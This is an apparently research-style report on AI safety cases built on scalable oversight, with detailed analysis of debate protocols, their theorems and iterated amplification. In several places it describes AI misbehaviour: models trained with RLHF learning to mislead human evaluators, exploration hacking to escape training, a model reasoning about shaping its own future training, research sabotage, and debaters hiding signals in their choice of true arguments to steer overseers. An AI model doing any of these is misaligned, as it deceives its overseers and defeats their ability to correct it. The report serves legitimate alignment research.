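# Whether oversight schemes other than debate can support a safety case based on the training signal

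## The safety argument and the three tests applied to each scheme

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that people can safely use a system in a particular setting. Whoever makes the case starts with one broad claim and breaks it into narrower ones until each rests on something a critic can examine, such as a proof, a test result or a threat analysis. The definition comes from the UK Ministry of Defence. In recent years, researchers and governments have taken up safety cases as a way to judge advanced AI.

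A developer can base a safety case on how the system was trained, which this report calls a training-signal safety argument. The developer shows that training rewarded honest answers, that it continued until honesty earned the most reward, and that the remaining errors are few enough to be tolerable. The only detailed published version is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written by four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. Their argument depends on debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judge picks the winner. Several other training methods pursue the same goal, but whether any of them could replace debate in the argument is an open question.

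### Why human feedback is not enough

Developers commonly train language models with human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and the developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict those ratings. The developer then adjusts the first model until its outputs score highly. This method rewards whatever people approve of, so it works well when they can tell good work from bad but otherwise pushes the model toward work that merely looks right.

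Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the gap between human approval and correctness. They used a standard RLHF pipeline to train two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. They then paid people to judge outputs from before and after training, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Approval rose by 9.4 and 6.0 percentage points in two question-answering runs, which used different reward models, and by 14.3 points in programming, but correctness barely changed. In one of the question-answering runs, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The question-answering model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence for its answers.

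The models were small, and the evaluators had little time. But Wen and colleagues could see the effect only because both tasks came with ground-truth labels (known correct answers). On work that no available judge can check, approval could rise in the same way, and nobody would have a measure of correctness to compare it with.

More time or better-paid evaluators would help only up to a point. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes the difficulty of judging hard tasks as a fundamental limit of the method, because people can give poor feedback on them even with perfect information and plenty of time. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), optimisation pressure during training also concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

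Scalable oversight is the problem of giving an AI accurate feedback on work that its human judges cannot evaluate unaided. Most proposed solutions give the judge help from other AI systems so that the reward tracks the truth. Meanwhile, as *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) described it, developers train models on tasks where someone can verify the answer, use them on tasks where nobody can, and hope that it works out. That still seems roughly true. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) reported no documented case of a leading AI lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

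### The four claims

The case that Buhl and colleagues sketch concerns an AI agent doing AI research inside a company. The fear is that it sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results. To prevent this the company trains it through debate to be honest, where "honest" simply means giving correct answers. (The variant they had in mind is prover-estimator debate, in which one AI breaks a claim into subclaims and the other puts a probability on each.) A developer would then have to defend four claims:

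1. Convergence: training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. Correctness: in any such equilibrium, the system answers wrongly in at most a small share of cases, written ε′.
3. No drift: while the system is in use, its error rate does not climb past a slightly higher ceiling, ε.
4. Tolerance: a system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this deployment.

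A game is in equilibrium when no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Here, a strategy is how the trained model plays across every debate it might enter. In an approximate equilibrium, players could still gain a little by changing strategy. An equilibrium is only local if small changes to the model bring no gain but a very different model would do much better. A global equilibrium excludes that case.

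UK AISI calls this style of reasoning an asymptotic guarantee, meaning a proof that a training process will meet some specification if it gets enough resources, such as good human data, training time and model capacity. Separate evidence then has to show that real training came close to that ideal. Pfau placed the approach between testing a model on examples, which can't cover every case in advance, and a full mathematical proof that a particular model behaves well, which seems out of reach.

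### M, the computation nobody can run

A developer can't confirm the correctness claim by checking the answers, because if anyone could check them there would be no need for debate. Buhl and colleagues avoid this problem by using a hypothetical computation they call M.

M is the exhaustive version of a debate. It contains every argument for and against an answer, every reply to each of those, and so on down to points small enough for a person to settle, with a judge (in practice a model imitating a human judge) ruling on each. If every point allowed ten replies and the exchange went six rounds deep, there would be a million endings to judge. For realistic questions, M is far too large to run. An actual debate follows only one path through this tree of arguments. The hope is that skilled debaters look ahead and steer toward the points that decide the matter, so that the side that wins the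 short debate would also have won the complete one. The paper that introduced debate compares this to the board game Go, where one game between strong players is decent evidence about which moves were best, although it visits almost none of the possible positions.

Given M, the correctness claim has two parts, that the protocol reproduces M and that M is mostly right. The error bounds add, so if the protocol departs from M on at most 2% of questions and M is wrong on at most 3%, the system is wrong on at most 5%. A theorem about the protocol establishes only the 2% bound.

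Buhl and colleagues want a mathematical proof that the protocol reproduces M. The main threat is the obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither AI can find with feasible computation, even if both know that a flaw exists. A real debate might therefore miss a flaw that M would expose by expanding the whole argument.

Whether M is mostly right is a messier question because it depends on people as much as on mathematics. Some truths may not break down into steps that a judge can follow, such as an experienced researcher's judgment about which project will work. Some falsehoods might survive because a debater uses a word in different senses in different branches, and a judge who sees only the end of one branch doesn't notice. Random mistakes by the judges should average out over training, but shared biases won't. Real training only approximates M, so the argument also needs most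 questions to be stable, meaning that small errors in the answers to sub-questions rarely change the final answer. The sketch leaves the space for evidence of this stability blank.

One critic challenged this half in a comment on the forum version of the sketch, which UK AISI posted. The critic argued that assuming good human input is not enough, because the idealised process must also find the truth in the cases people care about, and the critic found it very unclear whether it would. The objection also applies to other schemes whose answers are justified by appeal to an ideal process built out of human judgements. Proponents of any such scheme have to explain why that process would be right.

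### Exploration hacking

The convergence claim can fail in a way that is hard to detect. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviours that earn reward, but it can't strengthen those the model never tries. In exploration hacking, a model avoids certain high-reward behaviours during training so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it "prefers" humans not to know about. Training can still look successful, because the reward levels off just as it would at a real equilibrium.

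Buhl and colleagues therefore require exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models are not passing up substantial reward. They say they don't know how to get these guarantees. One of their ideas is to draw many attempts from a trusted model and keep the best, which gives a rough estimate of how much reward further exploration ought to find. Another is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly drops, it probably wasn't holding much back. They expect the eventual solution to need new techniques for looking inside models. They call their judgement that exploration hacking is the main obstacle "mostly a hunch". Training could also get stuck at a poor local solution without the models deliberately causing it.

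*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models could reason about suppressing their own exploration when given enough information about their training, but did not do so spontaneously. A later observation makes that finding a little less reassuring. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reported that the model sometimes reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions would affect later training, in settings that did not mention training. It appeared to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could serve other goals.

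People disagree about whether exploration guarantees make the alignment problem easier or just rename it. Buhl and colleagues see an advantage in asking whether a model is forgoing reward on a clear objective, which is a fairly well-defined question, rather than trying to detect "scheming", which nobody has defined well. The critic on UK AISI's forum post replied that a guarantee covering the worst case would amount to being able to extract anything the model knows that people can verify. Suppose the model knows an arbitrary password, and typing it would earn a reward. Ordinary search would never find the password, so the guarantee would require another way to get it out of the model, and a method that could do that would solve most of alignment.

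The two sides disagree about how strong the guarantee must be, but they are closer than they may seem. The critic thought it quite feasible to handle some cases of exploration hacking at some levels of capability, and the sketch covers only a system that is not extremely superhuman. The critic's second point is harder to dismiss. Further training will probably always make debaters somewhat better, so a developer needs some way to know how close to optimal is close enough.

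### Errors in use

The remaining two claims concern the period after training. To support the no-drift claim, the developer keeps judging the system's answers and retraining it during deployment, which is called online training. To support the tolerance claim, the developer picks a low-stakes setting, where a small number of bad actions cannot cause unacceptable harm. UK AISI points out that where errors occur matters as well as how many there are. Standard learning theory treats failures as random, but a sufficiently advanced model might choose where to fail. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error does as much damage as it could, and try to show that the deployment still avoids unacceptable harm.

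They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques", and they list better debate protocols, exploration guarantees and reliable human judgement among the things still missing.

### Three tests for any scheme

Very little in this structure mentions debate. Buhl and colleagues think it is "general enough to carry over to improved scalable oversight protocols with better properties", and Pfau, presenting the work a few weeks earlier, hoped that "you could drop in a different scalable oversight method". Neither remark shows that any particular alternative qualifies, but the four claims indicate what another scheme would have to provide.

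To support a safety case based on the training signal, an oversight scheme would first need an honest-equilibrium result, which is a proof that the answers are correct when every player in the training game plays its best strategy. Without one, showing that training converges to an equilibrium is not enough, because even perfect training might produce a skilful liar. The proof should also hold for players with realistic computing power. No developer will ever train players with unlimited computation, even though debate between such players can settle an enormous class of questions.

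An error bound is a proved upper limit on the share of wrong answers under stated assumptions, and an honest equilibrium alone does not provide one. Let rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose that every wrong answer earns the model at least *m* less than the best it could have earned on that question, and that training stops when the model's average reward is within *g* of the best possible. Then the share of wrong answers is at most *g*/*m*. With *g* = 0.01 and *m* = 0.2, that is 5%. If lying lowers the reward by only 0.001, the formula gives 10, which is useless as a limit on a share, even though honesty is still the best strategy. Real training always stops a little short of the best possible reward, so the correctness claim needs a game in which dishonesty lowers the reward enough to keep *g*/*m* small. It also needs some reason to trust whatever plays the part of M.

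Finally, the no-drift and tolerance claims require a deployment story, an account of how the error rate will stay at the level reached in training and remain harmless while the system is in use. If the plan relies on online training, the scheme must use few enough resources to keep producing rewards during everyday work.

The three tests do not include exploration guarantees because every scheme that trains by reward needs them, though some schemes may make them easier to obtain. Experiments do not offer a quick way to rank the schemes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compares debate, recursive reward modelling and a method that scores each step of a model's reasoning, and concludes that it is too early to rank them for agents in real use.

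This report considers five alternatives to debate. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it among copies of an AI assistant, and the developer trains the next assistant to match the combined answer. In recursive reward modelling, people evaluate an AI's work with help from assistants trained in earlier rounds of the same process. In prover-verifier training, a strong model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check, while the weaker model learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In consultancy, a single AI adviser argues for an answer to a judge, who can question the adviser before deciding. Market making trains one model to predict what a judge will believe in the end and another to produce information that shifts the prediction. The process stops when no further information would shift it.

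## What has been proved about debate

Debate is the scheme alternatives have to match, and researchers have been proving theorems about it since 2018. Most of this work addresses one weakness in the original proof, which assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Under realistic limits, a liar can sometimes win. Later protocols deal with this in different ways, and the newest, from October 2026, provides the strongest case for debate so far.

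### The original game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as a game in which two AI systems take turns making short statements and a judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

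Debates can stay short because the debaters keep narrowing the dispute. Suppose they disagree about how many prime numbers there are below 2^20, which is about a million. The debater defending a figure must give the count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and the opponent names that half. The defender then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

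Irving and colleagues proved that debate, with perfect play on both sides, gives the right answer to any problem a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, even if solving it directly would take astronomically long. In their only experiment, a toy one, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier, each trying to convince it of a different answer. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

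In the prime-counting debate, though, the opponent has to know which half contains the false count. It can find out by counting the primes itself, which is easy below a million but infeasible for numbers hundreds of digits long. This problem doesn't arise in the theorem because both debaters are assumed to have unlimited computing power.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported that when people played both debaters and the judge on physics questions, a dishonest debater could often produce an obfuscated argument. Its simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that the number is composite, meaning it is a product of smaller whole numbers, but finding those factors is far beyond either debater's ability.

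The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors. It picks a number X and offers two subclaims: there is no prime factor below X, and there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false, but it can't reliably tell which, because that would let it factor the number. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest debater splits the chosen range again, and the chance that the chosen subclaim is false shrinks with every round.

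Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a careful judge, who could learn that proofs of compositeness are easy to check and that factoring is hard. They worried more about the physics arguments, which had no such sign for a judge to look for. They say a debater can build one by picking a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, assuming it, and repeating. The debater ends up with many plausible subclaims, some of them false, and doesn't know which.

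Honest arguments can look the same. An expert may be right for reasons that take a layperson dozens of steps to follow, and one wrong step would invalidate the argument. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single point. If an argument has 100 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. So when a debater objects that an argument must contain a mistake but can't find it, the judge has no good way to tell whether the objection is honest.

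They concluded that debate can be trusted only when random checking would expose a false argument. Random checking would do this if the argument is small enough to search, or robust enough that only many errors together could overturn it.

### Making the argument small enough to search

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) studies debates in which the opponent can search the whole argument for errors. The defending debater writes out its entire reasoning in steps that a person could check, the opponent points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge rules on that step alone. An honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and it needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem would take. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument gets.

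The protocol can handle questions on which people disagree. For example, an AI reviewing research on caffeine and learning must leave out studies with clear flaws. The defender predicts what share of people would see a flaw in a given study. If it predicts three quarters and the opponent objects, human raters look at the study. The defender wins if the share of raters who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

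The fixed number of human judgements can still be large. With the constants printed in the paper, settling one such objection takes about 20 million judgements, even when a one-point shift in the raters' probabilities can move the final answer's probability by at most one point. The constants were not optimised in the proof, so a practical version could presumably use far fewer judgements.

The larger sacrifice was recursion, which had let the debaters leave most of the argument unstated and expand only the disputed part. Without it, a debater that had written a large piece of software would have to document why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of an AI that solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take 1,000 steps to explain to a person, so the full explanation has a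 million steps. A debate that expanded only the disputed step would need about 2,000, but the problem of obfuscated arguments returns, because there may be one false step among the first 1,000 that neither debater can identify without expanding them all.

### Prover-estimator debate

Two years later, the same three researchers brought recursion back by giving the opponent an easier job. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), the opponent only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

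This works for robust arguments, and the paper measures robustness with a number, ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer has at most a small chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that the overall answer changes is at most ρ times *e*, even if the errors are correlated. Suppose a claim depends on whether most studies of a drug found that it works, and two thirds of them did. Reversing the result would require overturning a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. If a claim instead needs all 99 of its supporting points to be true, an error in any one of them would change the answer, so ρ is 99.

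Here is a debate with ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, so d = 3:

1. The prover answers the main question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no. If it matches the prover's answer, the prover earns 1/256.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It also splits the question into subclaims that would settle it.
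3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The protocol compares what these new probabilities imply about the question with the estimator's earlier figure. If the earlier figure was wrong in the direction the prover named, the prover earns 1/64 of the gap on average. If the prover named the wrong direction, it loses that amount.
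5. The prover picks one subclaim to pursue, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 on it. The gap now counts for 1/16, and in the next round for 1/4.
6. The human judge rules on the last subclaim. The protocol compares this ruling with the estimator's probability, and the gap counts in full.

The prover and the estimator play a zero-sum game. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round so that a player whose lies are exposed late loses more than it gained from them earlier.

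Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two things about this game. The first, completeness, is that an honest prover earns at least 1/256 on average against any estimator, if it can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable. An estimator that misstates the opening probability gains 1/256 of the misstatement. But it must later contradict itself or be judged on a false figure, and it then loses at least 1/64 of the misstatement, four times what it gained.

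Soundness means that a dishonest prover does badly. For any prover, there is an estimator that can use the prover's abilities and has somewhat more computation. On average, the prover cannot distinguish this estimator's probabilities from the truth. In the factoring example, suppose the prover splits the possible factors into ten ranges. Exactly one range contains the smallest factor, so the estimator can give each range a one-in-ten chance. Whichever range the prover picks probably does not contain that factor, in which case the estimator is off by only a tenth and the prover can win very little.

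Soundness holds even when the prover's argument is unstable, so the stability requirement limits which questions debate can answer and does not make it less safe. But the result does not solve the problem Barnes and Christiano posed, of telling obfuscated arguments apart from honest ones that are equally unstable. The estimator can defeat both kinds by assigning middling probabilities, so an honest prover loses if its only argument is unstable.

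### The error bound and its price

Theorem 6.2 of the paper turns these results into the kind of error bound that a safety case needs. It concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds as well as it can. Here the prover commits first. The developer chooses a small number ε, and the theorem then has three conditions:

- The prover is unable to answer some of the subclaims on at most ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions.
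- Its arguments are unstable on at most ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions.
- Training brings both players to within ε/ρ^(d+1) of the best reward they could get.

If all three conditions hold, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in every such equilibrium. The 5ε is the sum of 2ε for questions where one of the first two conditions fails, 2ε for imperfect training, and ε for the limits on the estimator's computation.

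With ε = 1%, the error rate stays below 5%, but only under strict conditions. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, ρ^(d+1) is 256, so each of the first two conditions may fail on only about 0.004% of questions, or one in 25,600. They have to be this strict because an honest prover can count on gaining only 1/256 per debate but can lose about 1 in a debate that goes wrong. Training must also end within 0.00004 of the best achievable reward, in a game where a single ruling can shift the reward by up to 1.

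The computation the estimator needs grows with 1/η², where η is the most that a lying prover can gain on average after the opening payment. The theorem sets η to the same 0.00004, which makes 1/η² about 660 million. The computation also grows roughly eightfold with each subclaim added to a round, because the estimator has to account for every combination of true and false. If each round had ten subclaims, the full three-level argument would have only 1,000 endpoints, and checking them all would take far less computation. The protocol saves computation only on much deeper arguments, and even then the formula gives a lower total than an exhaustive check only if ρ² is smaller than the number of subclaims per round. These are upper limits from a proof, though, and a trained estimator might need much less.

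The theorem also had to be corrected because the first preprint, from June 2025, based its main result on a faulty definition of stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues fixed the definition in the July 2026 version. Their acknowledgements credit Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, with revealing that one author's understanding of earlier versions was incomplete. Buhl and colleagues had designed their safety case around the protocol before the first preprint appeared.

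Finally, the 5% is an average over a particular distribution of questions. The theorem does not guarantee that debate will reach the truth on any given question, which matters if a model can choose which questions to fail on.

### A protocol that works on every question

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), again including Jonah Brown-Cohen, found a simpler game for the same class of stable problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The defender splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The challenger then calculates ρ from the structure of the argument. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the defender loses immediately. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random, with odds based on how much the outcome depends on each one, and the debate continues on that subclaim. After d rounds the judge rules on the last subclaim.

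Suppose a defender says that 66 out of 99 papers support its claim, but most of the 99 don't. At least 17 of the 66 must then be false, so a paper picked at random from the 66 has about a one-in-four chance of being false. If the defender had said 50 out of 99, one false paper would be enough to change the result. The challenger would have to check all 50, so the rules let it reject the argument as too sensitive.

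In each round, the challenger therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of staying on the track of a lie. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, a single debate has at least a 1/64 chance of exposing a false answer. Repeating the debate about 190 times raises that to 95%. By comparison, the full argument would have 970,299 endpoints if each claim were split into 99 subclaims at every level.

Both protocols become more demanding as arguments get deeper. The figures below assume ρ = 4 and, for prover-estimator debate, ε = 1%.

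| Rounds of splitting | Prover-estimator: share of questions on which each of the first two conditions may fail | Prover-estimator: 1/η² | Newer protocol: minimum chance that one debate exposes a lie | Newer protocol: debates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.016% | 41 million | 1/16 | 47 |
| 3 | 0.0039% | 660 million | 1/64 | 191 |
| 5 | 0.00024% | 170 billion | 1/1,024 | 3,067 |

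The newer guarantee requires fewer resources and is also stronger, because it holds for each question separately, while the older one held only on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both players, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other player does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's, possibly in complicated ways. Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable without that dependence.

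The challenger only needs to work out how the defender's argument fits together, not whether any of its claims are true. For a simple rule such as a majority vote, an ordinary computer program could probably act as the challenger, leaving only one AI to train.

A developer could use this result in a safety case to bound the defender's error rate. A defender that gets at least 5% of questions wrong must, however cleverly it argues, lose an average of at least one debate in 1,280 against a challenger that follows the rules. So if the defender won all of about 3,800 such debates on randomly chosen questions, the developer could be 95% confident that this rate was below 5%. The developer wouldn't need to show that training had reached an equilibrium or that the model had explored every strategy. The conclusion would still cover only questions like those tested, and would depend on the model answering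 the same way in use and on the judge ruling correctly.

Li and colleagues also proved that, in general, no protocol can do much better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, asking for judgements without inspecting how people make them. With ρ = 4 at each of three levels, a checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 judgements, counting any that the challenger predicts for itself. This largely confirms what Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020. Unless someone finds a way around the black-box assumption, debaters with limited computation can settle only those deep arguments that random checking would settle.

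Debate would need much less human time if the debaters had unlimited computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of a debate the judge has to read in *Debate is efficient with your time*. One debater writes down every intermediate result, the other names the location of an error, and the judge checks that location. For an input of a million bits, the judge reads only about 20 bits, most of which identify where to look. It is not known whether realistic debaters could come close to this.

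### What the theorems take for granted

Debate needs stable arguments, and nobody knows how many important questions have them. Claims that draw on many separate pieces of evidence are good candidates, but mathematical proofs are not, since a proof fails if any step does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts and using debate for the fuzzier ones. A lot of AI research seems to fall in between.

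They also show how to make an unstable argument stable by taking a vote among many pieces of evidence for each point. The evidence must be independent, but the protocol doesn't check this. For example, twenty studies that all used the same faulty dataset would look like strong support. Independence is therefore a safety requirement with this technique, whereas a lack of stability would only have made the system less useful.

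The theorems also assume that the judge gets the final subclaims right. Even occasional mistakes matter, because the signal that exposes a liar is weak. In the three-round example, if judges wrongly ruled against an honest defender once in every 1,000 debates, that alone would raise the provable limit on its error rate to 6.4%. Mistakes that favour a false answer are worse, because they hide lies instead of making an honest system look bad.

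None of the protocols has a general answer to biases that most judges share. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), whose title states its conclusion, uses debate prompts that fix the evidence and conclusion of each speech and let a separate style plan determine how the speaker connects them. If such differences in presentation can sway a judge, a debater can gain an advantage without stating anything false.

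There is also little evidence about training. The proof for prover-estimator debate shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure for constructing it requires the true answers, so nobody could run it. A developer would instead train the estimator by ordinary means, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating it several times for every update to the prover. No published experiment appears to have done this. Existing experiments mostly test whether debate helps a weaker judge, often by comparing it with consultancy. The most similar large-scale system that Li and colleagues mention is DeepSeekMath-V2, which was trained for mathematical reasoning and uses one model to criticise a proof and another to criticise the criticism.

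Even a debater that wins honestly may do something its developer doesn't want. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater usually has many ways to win with true statements and can choose among them for reasons of its own. They studied doubly-efficient debate, where the defender reports a probability at each step and the judge tolerates small inaccuracies. A defender could shift every probability slightly up to signal one thing, or slightly down to signal another. No single shift would lose the debate, but the information adds up over the rounds, and doubling the size of the shifts roughly quadruples the information.

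Holland and colleagues propose a check for errors that lean the same way over many rounds. The check limits debaters' freedom to influence the judge through their choice of arguments but doesn't eliminate it, and it gives the judge more work. The same freedom probably exists in any debate that lets debaters choose their arguments. If so, an AI doing research inside a company could give correct answers and still choose its evidence to steer what its overseers believed about something else.

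## Iterated amplification and the tree of human consultations

Iterated amplification trains a model to copy the answers a person would give with that model's help, whereas debate rewards a model for winning arguments about its answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks that nobody can demonstrate or judge unaided, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system.

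### The training loop

The loop has four steps:

1. A person receives a question and puts a series of sub-questions to copies of the model. For the transit designs, these might cover construction costs, likely usage and possible failures. The person then answers the original question in light of the replies.
2. A second model learns to imitate the person's part of the work, so that the developer can produce many more answers without using up human time.
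3. The developer trains the main model to give the combined answer directly, without asking any sub-questions.
4. The improved model takes over as the assistant, and the loop starts again.

The model starts by answering at random, so at first the person can answer only questions they need no help with. The model learns those answers, the person uses the model to answer slightly harder questions, and the process repeats. The copies don't have to work together efficiently. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies under a person's direction do 10% better than one copy alone, the model still has something to learn from.

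"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" tested iterated amplification on five small algorithmic problems. In one, the model was given a shuffle of 64 items and had to work out where an item would end up after as many as 63 repeats. A hand-written program, not a human, split each question, for example by turning 40 repeats into 20 repeats followed by another 20, and it looked up the result of a single shuffle directly. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program per task, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers.

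So the loop can work when there are good ways to split a question. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments provided no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real problems.

Eight years later, nobody appears to have published a large-scale version in which people split the questions. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) introduced language models trained by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", but these models improve their own answers by reasoning for longer, checking their work or sampling several responses. The company then trains them to give the improved answers directly. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extended this to a model with 671 billion parameters, whose chains of reasoning were 60% shorter than DeepSeek R1's. No person splits the questions or combines the replies, so a safety argument based on human judgement doesn't apply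 to these models.

Deep Cogito argues that the overseer's intelligence does not limit this kind of training. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) gives some reason to doubt how far it can go. In that study, a model trained itself on problems with an exact automatic checker. It improved each round, but the gains didn't accelerate, and the original model still solved more problems than the trained one if it had enough attempts at each.

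Other researchers have kept the splitting but dropped the step that trains a model to answer without it. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) had a model call itself on parts of a long prompt while answering, and trained a small model to do this. In the version that *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) analysed, each call opens a fresh copy that sees only its own sub-question. Here, too, the model decides how to split the task. One reason to leave this to the model, given in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025), is that human splitting is hard to scale to complex tasks. That paper proposes training a reasoning model to break tasks into parts that people can still guide.

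### A target known in advance

Amplification's main attraction is that a developer can describe the goal of training before it starts. In 2016 Christiano defined an ideal called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question with help from a machine, and the machine answers exactly as that person would if they also had the machine. This produces a tree of copies of that person, each consulting further copies. If training works perfectly, the model gives the answers this tree would give.

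Imitation also involves no contest that a model could win by lying persuasively. The model scores best by matching the combined answer, and making a wrong answer more persuasive doesn't make it a better match.

HCH also closely resembles M, the exhaustive debate that nobody can run. Irving, one of debate's inventors, describes debate and amplification as ways to speed up a very large computation, which is M for debate and HCH for amplification. A developer using amplification therefore has to show that HCH is mostly right and that training reproduces it.

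Most of the evidence that M is right would also support HCH, and the doubts about shared biases and unstable questions apply to it too. HCH may better handle one problem that Buhl and colleagues raised for M, which is that a word can change meaning between branches. A person in the tree chooses the sub-questions and reads the replies together, so they have a chance to notice the change. But unlike M, which contains every possible argument, HCH contains only the lines of inquiry that its people think to pursue.

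Nobody knows how much such a tree could work out. Someone in a forum discussion asked about a tree with ten levels, in which each person has one day and can ask ten sub-questions, for a total of about a billion person-days. One respondent guessed that people who knew no calculus could work out general relativity this way, but added that most people were less optimistic.

The theorems about debate concern players who try to win, so they don't show that imitation reproduces HCH. A developer using amplification would need to prove that separately.

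### Answers that support themselves

The counterpart of an honest equilibrium is a fixed point, meaning a model whose direct answer to every question matches the answer a person would give with its help. Training has nothing left to correct in such a model.

HCH is the only fixed point if every sub-question is smaller than the question it came from, people can answer the smallest questions alone, and a person who gets the same replies to their sub-questions always gives the same answer. At a fixed point, the model has to answer the smallest questions as people do unaided. Those answers determine the replies a person receives for questions one size up, so each of those questions also has only one possible answer. The same reasoning extends to questions of any size.

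When questions don't shrink, this proof fails. One forum discussion of HCH gave this example:

- The first person must answer "What is 100 + 100?" and has a budget of three. They ask a second person, "What is 2 × 100?"
- The second person has a budget of two and asks a third, "What is 100 + 100?"
- The third person has no budget left for a consultation and guesses 150.

Each person passes the guess back up the chain, and the first person answers 150. The sum stands in for a question that nobody in the chain can answer alone. A larger budget wouldn't help, because as long as everyone keeps rephrasing the question, the final answer is whatever the last person guesses.

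Without a budget, nobody ever has to guess, even at the last step. Suppose people always answer the sum by asking for the product, and the product by asking for the sum. A model that answers 150 to both questions matches the combined answer every time, so its training error is zero. The same is true of a model that answers 200 to both, or 7, so the training error doesn't distinguish the correct answer from the others. If the model answered 150 to one question and 200 to the other, fully retraining it each round would swap the two answers.

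Persuasion can also return this way. Participants in another discussion imagined a "universal answer" that leads anyone who reads it to give the same answer. Training doesn't reward the model for finding such an answer, but if the model ever gave it, the loop would preserve it.

A model can learn a task even when the question is circular, as one of the 2018 experiments showed. To find the first step on the shortest route between two points, the splitting program passed the same question back to the model. It also considered an alternative, often a random neighbouring point, checked which candidates were neighbours and kept the one closer to the destination. Checking the network exposed some wrong answers, and the random alternatives gave the program a chance to find better ones.

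People could avoid loops by asking only smaller questions, or by passing down the whole chain of earlier questions so that others can spot a repeat. It is easy to tell which of two arithmetic questions is smaller, but often not for questions such as whether a research plan is promising. Debate has an advantage here because an opponent can point out a circular argument if it is short enough to fit in the debate.

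Amplification therefore has an honest-equilibrium result only for questions that people reliably split into smaller ones, and only if HCH answers those questions correctly.

### How errors build up

The uniqueness proof assumes perfect imitation. Suppose instead that each answer at the bottom of the tree has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. If each person asks five sub-questions and the tree has four levels of splitting, there are 625 such answers, and the probability that all of them are right is 0.99^625, or about 0.2%. For all of them to be right 95% of the time, each answer could be wrong only about once in 12,000 tries.

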